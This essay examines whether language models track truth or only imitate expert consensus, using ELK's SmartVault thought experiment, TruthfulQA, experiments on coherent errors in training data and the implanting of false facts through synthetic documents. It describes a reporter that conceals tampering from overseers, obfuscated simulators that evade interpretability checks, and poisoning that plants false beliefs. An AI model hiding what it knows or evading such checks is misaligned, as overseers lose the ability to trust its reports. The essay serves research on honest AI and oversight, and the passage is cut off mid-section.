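# Separating truth from expert consensus in language models with historically overturned scientific beliefs

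## Two kinds of model that give the same answers

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them factual questions about medicine, law, history and science. When a model answers correctly, its answer may depend on what is true or only on what well-informed people believe. These two kinds of model usually give the same answers, because well-informed people are usually right. Their answers differ when expert consensus, the answer most qualified specialists would have given at a particular date, is mistaken. The history of science contains many such mistakes, and researchers have begun to use them as test questions for language models.

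### How a language model learns from human text

A language model is built on a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers train the network. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the connections so that the network does a little better.

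*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the training task as predicting what comes next, given the opening of a document such as a book, a news article or a web forum conversation. The network does well when it assigns a high probability to the words the human author went on to write. If those words are false, training still rewards the network for predicting them.

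Such training still teaches a network a lot about the world. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the rest reliably requires some grasp of long multiplication. But the network also learns about writers in the same way. It needs a model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and a model of each participant, including what that participant thinks, to continue a forum discussion.

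In post-training, developers turn this predictor of documents into an assistant. They may show it good answers to copy, and they also use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely and penalised ones less so. The reward can come from people who rate the answers, or from an automatic check on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Marks and colleagues write that developers use this process to reinforce helpful and accurate responses. A computer can check a sum or run a program without relying on anyone's opinion. For a question about the cause of a disease, the grade has to come from a human rater, a reference answer that somebody wrote, or another model that learned to grade from human judgements, so the reward goes to whatever humans take to be accurate.

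Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a network has learned to simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. On their reading, the training made a nineteenth-century speaker more probable. The network may still have what it learned about the present-day country, even though it now gives that speaker's beliefs.

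### Truth-trackers and human-belief simulators

A *truth-tracker* is a model whose answers depend on what is true, as far as its evidence allows, even where informed humans believe otherwise. It can still be wrong, because its evidence may be thin or misleading. A *human-belief simulator* is a model whose answers reproduce what some group of humans believes, and it can be right nearly all the time. It could combine the views of thousands of writers, give more weight to the reliable ones, and work out what the group would say about a question nobody has written about. A single model may do both, for example by tracking truth in arithmetic and simulating belief in medicine.

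Research has not supported the idea that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, though many people believe it. When asked whether it does, a simulator of the general public answers yes. A truth-tracker answers no, but so does a simulator of doctors who know the research, so you can't tell these two models apart from that answer alone.

Stomach ulcers are a more telling case. In 1980 most specialists blamed excess acid, often aggravated by stress. Over the following decade Barry Marshall and Robin Warren built the case that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers. Given today's literature, a truth-tracker and a simulator of specialists would both give the bacterium as the cause. Given only the text and data of 1980, the simulator would give acid, while the truth-tracker's answer would depend on how much the evidence could support. Pathologists had reported spiral bacteria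 in human stomachs since early in the century, so a truth-tracker might have assigned infection some probability, unlike the textbooks, but the evidence could hardly have justified certainty.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The clearest statement of this distinction comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems under human control. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed plan of action and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the forecast video. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, also yields a reassuring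 video. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way, and the problem is how to extract this latent knowledge.

An obvious approach is to attach a second output to the predictor, a *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple situations where humans can be confident of the answer and hope it still answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do well in this training.

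The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond's points are and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The *human simulator* uses only the video and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. If the diamond is safe, both models answer "yes" when asked whether it is on the pedestal. If a thief has taken it and a hacked camera hides the theft, only the direct translator answers "no".

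Training cannot choose between the human simulator and the direct translator by their answers, because they give the same answers in every situation simple enough for humans to label correctly. If the human labellers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the direct translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for lay readers, applies the argument to chatbots. Suppose developers reward a model for a long list of right answers and penalise it for wrong ones. The rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the list as well as the rule "tell the truth", and fits it better if the list contains an error. One error among thousands would probably have little effect, but an error that a whole profession shares could have more, because it would recur many times, always in the same direction.

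Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity, for example, might rule out a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Their counterexample is a predictor whose model of the world is so large and so different from human concepts that translating it is more complex than simulating a human. The Alignment Research Center invited proposals from outsiders in early 2022, and its *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One group of entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or secretly gone. The Center replied that a human simulator could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story a human would find plausible.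 It found a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals.

These are worst-case arguments. The Center drops a proposal once anyone can describe a coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely, so the results show only that the proposals are not guaranteed to work. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces human simulators.

The SmartVault story also differs from the case of a mistaken expert consensus because it assumes that the predictor has the right answer inside it. To correctly answer a question that experts got wrong, a language model must work out from the evidence that they were wrong, and then say so. If either step fails, it gives the experts' answer. Some researchers therefore look inside the network with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that use the network's internal activity to sort true statements from false ones.

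### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was an early and influential attempt to measure how much language models imitate human error. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They test for *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because such answers are common in its training text. For example, GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that knuckle-cracking may lead to arthritis, repeating a claim that people write. When it multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14812, it made a different kind of error, because it had not learned multiplication well enough.

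To find such questions, Lin and colleagues wrote some that some people would get wrong, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 similar ones without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" qualified. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access.

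Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Selecting the questions against GPT-3 must have lowered its score somewhat, but the trend also appeared in the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used in the selection. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions did not cause their errors on the originals. The larger models seem to have failed because they were better at imitating popular text.

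That result no longer holds. In January 2025, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's makers, reported that the most capable models often scored highest and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. The paper attributed much of the improvement to post-training, since models without it scored well below chat models of similar general ability.

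Some of the scores are also hard to interpret because the wording of the answers can give away the correct one. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's makers released a two-choice version in response. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) then found in *Judging by the Cover* that six surface features of the answers, such as length, negation and hedging, pick out the correct one 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the predictive power came from negation, which is unsurprising in a test about misconceptions, where the true answer is often some form of "no".

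Even a version without these cues would not show whether a model tracks truth or expert consensus. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true if it describes the literal truth about the world, but they needed an answer key to apply that standard. They describe their standard as similar to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, and they attached a supporting source to each question's answers. The key is in effect what informed people believed in 2021. A model can pass by imitating a well-read doctor or a careful encyclopedia editor, without tracking anything beyond their opinion. The rise in scores since 2021 could mean that models have come to track truth, or equally that post-training has moved them from imitating the public to imitating experts.

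### The ladder of simulators

Human-belief simulators differ in whom they imitate. From least to most informed, this could be the average writer in the model's training text, the typical expert, or the best-informed expert, who has read the latest work and weighs it well. The ulcer question can tell these three kinds of simulator apart if we vary the date at which the model's evidence stops.

| What the answer follows | Evidence up to 1980 | Evidence up to 1990 | Evidence up to today |
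|---|---|---|---|
| Average writer | Stress | Stress | Often still stress or spicy food |
| Typical expert | Excess acid | Mostly excess acid | Bacterium |
| Best-informed expert | Excess acid | Bacterium | Bacterium |
| Truth, as far as the evidence allows | Perhaps acid, with infection left open | Bacterium | Bacterium |

A test of popular misconceptions exposes the errors of the average writer, and a test on recent findings that most practitioners haven't yet absorbed, such as the ulcer research of 1990, exposes those of the typical expert. The best-informed expert is wrong only where the whole field is wrong, which in the table happens only in the 1980 column.

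Christiano and colleagues found the same pattern with the SmartVault, where each improvement in the labels ruled out one simulator but left a better-informed one. They first proposed that one person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label what really happened. This rules out a reporter that simulates an onlooker, but leaves one that draws the best inferences possible within the human picture of the world. They next supposed that AI assistants help people improve that picture, but this still leaves a reporter that reasons within the best picture humans could come to understand. Ordinary post-training may work similarly: as developers hire more knowledgeable raters and write better reference answers, they penalise popular errors and then the errors of average practitioners, but they cannot penalise an error that their best advisers share.

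The top rung is also hard to rule out because a model that imitates good experts will, like them, correct misconceptions, cite studies, admit doubt and change its mind when new results come in. None of this behaviour is therefore evidence that the model tracks truth. Researchers also can't simply list the questions that today's best-informed experts get wrong, because anyone who could show the errors would soon change those experts' minds.

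## Why only questions that experts got wrong can tell the two apart

Historians can list many questions that earlier experts got wrong. If a model has only the evidence those experts had, its answers to these questions can show whether it follows the evidence or the consensus. No number of questions that the experts got right can show this. A short calculation shows why, and roughly how many questions a test needs.

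### The likelihood ratio

Suppose every question has two possible answers, one true and one false. A truth-tracker gives the true answer with probability *a*, and a simulator of experts gives the consensus answer with probability *b*. The *likelihood ratio* of an answer is the probability that a truth-tracker would give it divided by the probability that a simulator would. After seeing the answer, we multiply our odds that the model is a truth-tracker rather than a simulator by this ratio. A ratio above 1 therefore favours the truth-tracker, a ratio below 1 favours the simulator, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

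Where the consensus is right, the simulator is correct with probability *b*, so a correct answer has a ratio of *a*/*b*. Both probabilities are high on these questions, so the ratio is close to 1. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.95, for example, it is about 0.95. If the two models are equally accurate, the ratio is exactly 1 for both right and wrong answers, and even a thousand such questions provide no evidence for either model.

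Where the consensus is wrong, the simulator is correct only when it departs from the consensus, which happens with probability 1 − *b*. A correct answer then favours the truth-tracker by *a*/(1 − *b*), and a wrong one counts against it by (1 − *a*)/*b*. If the answers are independent, the ratios multiply, so *k* correct answers to *n* questions give

(*a*/(1 − *b*))^*k* × ((1 − *a*)/*b*)^(*n* − *k*).

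On 20 independent questions of this kind, a simulator with *b* = 0.95 would get about one right, while a fairly capable truth-tracker with *a* = 0.7 would get about 14 right. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the truth-tracker by 14, and each wrong one multiplies them by about 0.32, so 14 correct answers and 6 wrong ones multiply them by about 10¹³. Someone who initially thought a simulator a million times more likely would then favour the truth-tracker by about ten million to one.

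Each answer shifts the odds less if the truth-tracker is weak. With *a* = 0.2, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 4 and a wrong one by 0.84.

| Correct answers out of 20 | Ratio if the truth-tracker has *a* = 0.7 | Ratio if the truth-tracker has *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000004 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.9 million | 190,000 |
| 14 | 11 trillion | 96 million |

Only one correct answer nearly rules out a capable truth-tracker, but the odds against a weak one are only about seven to one. A model that fails the test may therefore be a simulator, or it may follow the evidence too poorly for the difference to show. More questions would make a weak truth-tracker easier to distinguish from a simulator. For example, 20 correct answers out of 100 would favour a weak truth-tracker over a simulator by more than a million to one.

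The ratio compares only two kinds of model, and a real model may be neither. A model that answers at random would get about ten questions right, and so would one that contradicts experts half the time out of habit. That score would be overwhelming evidence for a truth-tracker according to the table. A test therefore also needs upheld beliefs, which are consensus claims that survived a serious challenge, because both models would do badly on them.

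The questions must also be independent. If the 20 questions came from five mistaken theories, and a model always got the four questions on each theory all right or all wrong, the test would effectively have five questions. Three right out of five gives a ratio of about 270, which is still useful but far below trillions.

### The hindsight problem

The calculation assumes that the simulator imitates the experts who were wrong. A current chatbot's training text also includes the experts who corrected them, so a simulator of today's specialists answers the ulcer question correctly with probability *b*, and the ratio for a correct answer falls back to *a*/*b*. The question can therefore distinguish the two kinds of model only if their training text predates the correction.

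Telling a model to ignore everything it learned from after a certain date is an obvious remedy, but it only partly worked when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. A model's cutoff is the date after which no text is meant to enter its training data. Some of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model had probably read the outcomes. The others resolved after the latest cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both sets equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

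A comparison of two models suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text extended past those questions, while GPT-5.1's stopped earlier. On questions that neither model could have seen resolved, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Li and colleagues found that the instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections so heavily. Famous scientific reversals are probably more like elections in this respect. Checking the model's reasoning for anachronisms doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked for written reasoning, more than 98% of it contained no reference to later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge.

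Better instructions reduce the problem. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B that its knowledge ended in or before the year of a historical event, then asked whether the event had occurred. Across 900 events, it correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with a plain instruction, and 90% of the time when it first had to restate its cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact. Both instructions worked less well on questions where later events bore only indirectly on the answer. Across three models, the plain instruction worked on 39% to 62% of these questions and the improved one on 59% to 70%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success from 51% to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought back later facts. Questions about overturned beliefs are often of this indirect kind. For example, a model can avoid mentioning that antibiotics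 cure ulcers and still favour infection as the cause because it has read about the cure.

Role-play seems to have the same weakness. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The models readily asserted the false beliefs of the period, but truth probes showed little change in the models' internal representations of those beliefs. The modern knowledge was probably still present and able to influence other answers.

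Even modest leakage, meaning later knowledge that gets in despite the cutoff, greatly weakens the test. In the example with 20 questions and a score of 14, if the simulator draws on today's experts instead of those of the time for 10% of the questions, the ratio falls from about 10¹³ to about 10⁷. At 28%, the failure rate of the plain instruction in the test on historical events, it falls to about 800. At 72% it is 1, and the score provides no evidence. Researchers seldom know the true fraction, so a sceptic can explain away a good score by assuming that leakage was high.

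### Three conditions for a discriminating item

A discriminating item is a question to which a truth-tracker and a human-belief simulator should give different answers. For a test set at some date *t*, it has to meet three conditions:

- expert consensus at *t* was wrong;
- evidence against the consensus was already available at *t*;
- the model knows nothing from after *t*.

If the consensus was right, a truth-tracker and a simulator give the same answer, as shown above. If there was no evidence against the consensus, a truth-tracker has no basis for rejecting it and would be right only as often as a simulator. Then *a* = 1 − *b*, and the ratio is 1 whichever answer the model gives. If the model was trained on later work, a simulator can get the right answer from the experts who corrected the mistake.

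A good item needs a mistaken consensus and evidence against it. As that evidence builds up, a truth-tracker becomes more likely to be right, but experts also start to change their minds. Good items therefore come from the interval after the evidence appears and before the consensus changes, which for ulcers was roughly the 1980s. The best-informed experts change their minds first, so an item that separates a truth-tracker from a simulator of them has to come from early in that interval, when the evidence is weakest and *a* is lowest. A test therefore needs the most questions to rule out a simulator of the best-informed experts.

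The model's training text must end before the belief was overturned, and developers' published cutoffs are only a rough guide to when it ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish these dates to warn users about stale answers, and that a model's knowledge can run a few months past them. A model can't know about events after its release unless someone later adds news to the standing instructions it receives. Every current chatbot has been trained on text from decades after the 1980s, so to test a belief overturned then, researchers need a period-restricted model, trained from scratch only on text from before an early cutoff.

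The alternative is to ask a current model about a current consensus and wait to see whether that consensus is overturned. The correction can't leak to the model because it doesn't exist yet. But it may take decades to arrive, and nobody knows in advance which beliefs will be overturned.

### Simulators that could still pass

Even a perfect set of items only separates a truth-tracker from a simulator of the consensus, so a simulator of other people might pass. In 1985, for example, a model that imitated Marshall and Warren would have given the right cause of ulcers. If it agreed with every dissenter, it would fail on upheld beliefs, where the dissenters were wrong. To pass on both overturned and upheld beliefs, it would have to pick out the dissenters who were right. If it did so by judging their evidence, it would be doing what a truth-tracker does. But it might instead rely on social signs,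 such as a dissenter's reputation or a growing number of citations, which could work fairly well without any understanding of the science.

A model might also simulate an expert with unlimited time. Christiano and colleagues describe a SmartVault camera with a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. An operator exploits one of them. An onlooker happens to check three others, finds nothing, and concludes that all is well. A model simulating an onlooker who checks all hundred would catch the attack without using any idea that humans lack. In medicine, the equivalent is a hypothetical 1980 specialist who has read every pathology report of the century and checked each possible cause against them. That specialist might well have taken infection seriously. A simulator of this specialist would answer differently from a truth-tracker only when the right answer depends on something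 no expert of the time could have worked out. The condition on evidence excludes many such questions.

A model that simulates future experts is even harder to detect. Some contest entries proposed training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers, written H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(*N*), in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replied that the model might instead learn to imitate H(*M*), an overseer more careful than any in the training data but still fallible. Labelling each judgement with its place in the sequence does not solve the problem, because the model could learn how the labels relate to the judgements and then behave unpredictably when given a label outside its training range.

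Old scientific text has a similar structure, because it records what experts believed in 1950, 1960 and 1970. A model trained on it could extrapolate to what they would believe in 1990, and so pass a test that is set in 1980. No historical test can rule this out, because its answer key is the opinion of later experts. Forecasting that opinion without having read it would still be impressive, and would often require judging which evidence will hold up. The two models would differ only where later experts are also wrong, and nobody can grade those questions yet.

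Several entrants in the Center's contest proposed getting round this by searching inside the reporter for the model of human reasoning that any human simulator has to contain. Researchers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, or measure how much they had to change the reporter before it predicted people well. Either way, they would penalise a reporter that was easy to turn into a predictor of human behaviour.

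The Center's counterexample is an *obfuscated human simulator*. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is very hard to adapt to any other purpose. As an extreme case, the Center cites indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling a program so that it still runs but its code is useless for anything else. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but if simulating a human is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge honestly, the scrambled simulator can still be simpler than the direct translator. A training process that favours simple solutions and penalises recognisable simulators would then produce the scrambled simulator.

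Obfuscation hides how a model works without changing its answers, so an obfuscated simulator of the 1980 consensus would still answer that acid causes ulcers and fail the test. An obfuscated simulator of a better informed person is harder to detect, because it could pass the test and researchers who looked inside would find no sign of simulation. This is a worst-case argument. Ordinary training doesn't penalise recognisable simulators, so there is little reason to expect an obfuscated one to arise by accident. Still, failing to find a model of human reasoning inside a network is weak evidence that the network tracks truth.

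### Whether a base model can be anything but a simulator

Some researchers would reject the test for a *base model*, one that has been through pre-training only. They argue that such a model can contain only human simulators, because it learns to predict human-written text and has no other source of facts. The closest thing to knowledge of its own would be pooled human opinion, weighted by the evidence, which it then adjusts to suit the supposed writer. This objection applies to period-restricted models, which are base models at least before any post-training.

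The main reply, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), is that predicting a text can require more knowledge than writing it did. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factorise. A scientific paper's results section is similar. Its authors wrote down what happened in their experiment, but a model has to work out what would happen. If the result surprised the authors, their beliefs are a poor guide to it, so training rewards knowledge that they lacked.

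Yudkowsky's critics in the comments under the essay agree that training goes on rewarding improvement past the human level, but point out that training a network on a demanding task doesn't guarantee that it will master the task. No one expects a language model to factorise large numbers just because they appear in its training text. One critic adds that the question matters less now that developers also train models in many other ways, though this point applies less to base models trained on old text.

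Another reply is that a model must represent reality and belief separately to predict text well. Suppose children in a story run to the kitchen for biscuits that their father has already eaten. To predict what happens next, the model must represent both that the tin is empty and that the children expect biscuits. But the story includes the fact that the biscuits are gone. When a whole profession is mistaken, the training text might not contain the right answer anywhere, and the model would have to infer it from scattered observations.

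The replies show that a base model could track truth, but they don't show that any existing model does. The claim that base models only simulate people also can't be tested until its defenders say whom the models simulate. If they mean the experts of the period, a base model should get about one question right in the 20-question example, and a score of 14 without leakage would refute the claim. If they also allow a pooled opinion that weighs the evidence better than any expert alive at the time did, almost any score is consistent with the claim.

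The replies also suggest that the wording of an item matters. A base model completing the sentence "The main cause of stomach ulcers is" predicts what an author would write, and in 1980 most authors would have written "excess acid". The same model might do better at predicting the results of an antibiotic trial, because those results depend on what causes ulcers and not on what authors believe.

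## How training could favour truth over a mistaken consensus

Pre-training rewards a network for predicting text, whether the text is true or false. Suppose a fraction *q* of the authors who finish the sentence "The main cause of stomach ulcers is" blame acid, and the rest blame an infection. If the network gives acid the probability *p*, its average penalty on that sentence is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

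which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The network therefore does best by matching how often authors give each answer. If 95% of them blame acid, it should give acid a probability of 95%, whatever really causes ulcers. A pull towards the truth would have to come from the way networks learn or from other text that conflicts with the consensus, unless developers add a reward that doesn't depend on what authors wrote.

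### Random errors and coherent errors

Some errors might be harder for networks to learn than others. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on text that contradicts itself. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, such as 2*x* + 11 in place of 2*x* + 15. In another they were coherent, meaning that a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type. One such rule expanded *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c* instead of *ab* + *ac*. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format.

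Researchers usually score such models by pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this score can be high even if the model has no preference for the truth. Suppose a random error can take 12 forms and the model can't tell which will appear. If it gives half its probability to the correct solution and splits the other half among the errors, each error gets about 4%, and the correct solution easily beats any one of them. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have appeared:

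share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(error) over all possible errors).

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50% on this measure.

| Parameters in the model | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: correct share | Coherent errors: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% | 47% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% | 48% |
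| 86 million | 87% | 59% | 49% |

Parameters are the adjustable connection strengths in a network. The last column covers only solutions of equal length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability. With random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability, a real but modest preference that pair accuracy greatly overstates. Small models put some probability on wrong answers that never appeared in their training text, even after training on correct solutions alone, so the low shares of the smallest models don't mean that they preferred errors.

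When the errors were coherent, no model in the table preferred the truth. Krestnikov found the same contrast in models with a more modern design and up to 3.08 billion parameters. They chose correctly 54% to 57% of the time with random errors and 49% to 51% with coherent ones. The result for coherent errors also held in ordinary prose. In one set of Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. After training on a mixture of true and altered paragraphs, the models preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs.

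Data compression offers a possible explanation. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and a compressor can store a rule once and apply it everywhere. A coherent false rule takes about as little space as the true one, so a network can learn both, and compression does not favour one over the other. Random errors follow no rule, so the network has to memorise them one by one.

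Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown that compression is the cause. The first version of the paper relied on an experiment that raised the number of competing false rules from one to two. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at 48%, so the increase came only from splitting the probability among more errors. In another experiment, Krestnikov varied the number of arbitrary constants in a single false rule from 1 to 64. If networks penalised complicated falsehoods, the correct share should have risen with the number of constants, but for the 86-million-parameter model it was 56% with one constant and 51% with 64.

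The share did depend on whether a model could predict the error. Krestnikov took about 17 possible wrong answers per problem and used the last digit of one number in the problem to choose which of them appeared. Models could learn this pattern, and the correct share fell to about 44%, which removed the slight advantage that truth had over random errors. This isn't clear evidence that the models came to prefer the falsehood, because the correct answer still got more probability than the particular wrong answer in the text, and the models may simply have become less sure of their arithmetic.

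A mistaken consensus is usually also the majority view, which makes it harder for training to favour the truth. When coherent errors made up 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Random errors had much less effect. Even when they outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct answer 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict. Training may therefore correct for experts who are wrong in different ways, but probably not for experts who all make the same mistake.

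### What could expose a coherent theory

Overturned theories were mostly coherent in this sense. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Anyone who knew the theory could predict much of what its supporters would write about charcoal, rust or breathing. The acid theory of ulcers likewise led to consistent advice on diet, drugs and surgery. Judging by Krestnikov's results, a network would learn such theories as readily as true ones.

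But a scientific theory also has to fit measurements, and the false rules in these experiments did not. Metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if burning releases a substance, as phlogiston theory held. Many people with ulcers produce normal amounts of acid, and ulcers often came back after patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs. A network that predicts such observations well might come to favour a theory that explains them.

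The network could also learn the anomalies as separate facts without revising the theory. Writers who accept a theory tend to report an anomaly together with an excuse for it. For example, some chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. The network then learns the excuse as well. The experiment with 64 constants suggests that the penalty for this added complexity is small, though a table of numbers in an arithmetic rule is only a crude stand-in for the excuses of a real theory.

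A mistaken belief's conflict with a well-established theory may be harder to explain away. Before geologists accepted that continents move, many explained matching fossils in Africa and South America by land bridges that had since sunk into the Atlantic. Geophysicists already had good evidence that continental rock is less dense than the rock under the oceans, and so could not sink into it. A model that had learned both subjects could detect the contradiction even if few authors mentioned it.

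Krestnikov has some evidence that such links help. When the coherent false problems included checks that depended on another area of mathematics, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the largest. Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy here, so the true effect may be smaller. One coherent false rule also fared worse against the truth without any added checks. This rule, which had a single constant, altered only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov offers no explanation, but the correct working around the error might have counted against the rule. Researchers have begun to look for similar effects in models trained only on old physics and astronomy.

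### Implanted false facts

Experiments on a much larger model also suggest that a false belief is weakest where it conflicts with a lot of other knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, then had another model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama (trained it further) on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

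The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned recent events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most absurd contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply the model held each belief. For example, after training it to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F, they asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets. They also told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, and had a second model argue against the belief over four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived these tests, and the model sometimes tried to persuade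 the second model.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false beliefs either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and gave it up to 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to examine them critically. In one case the model recalled that 350°F is the common advice and still settled on 450°F. A model that has absorbed a false consensus may therefore not escape it just by reasoning for longer.

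The egregious facts were the brittle ones. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Truth probes also separated most egregious facts from true ones, but classed most of the more plausible falsehoods as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them, but missed all the invented events from after the model's cutoff and three of the five from before it.

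Overturned beliefs probably resemble the subtle falsehoods more than the egregious ones. They look absurd now because later science contradicts them, but they fitted most of what people knew at the time. A period-restricted model would also lack the later science, so little of its knowledge would conflict with such a belief. The invented documents in the experiments all supported the false fact, whereas a real scientific literature also contains failed predictions and dissent. However, Llama had already learned the truth from its original training, and 40,000 documents were still enough to displace it.

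Stating a false fact in the prompt has a weaker effect. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs implanted this way collapsed under pressure, and Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to hold them more firmly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting a short statement of the assumed fact before each document. They then gave the model new false facts in the same format. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new fact as the model's own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

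These beliefs were still less robust than implanted ones when a user pushed back, especially if the claims were egregiously false. But the model had learned a general habit of reasoning from the assumptions in its context. Scientific papers also open by stating their assumptions, so ordinary pre-training might teach a similar habit, which would make a model better at simulating the experts who wrote the papers.

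### Rare facts and new discoveries

To replace a mistaken theory, a model must also come up with the correct alternative, which its training text may never state. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ability depends on the number of *monofacts*, facts that appear exactly once in the text.

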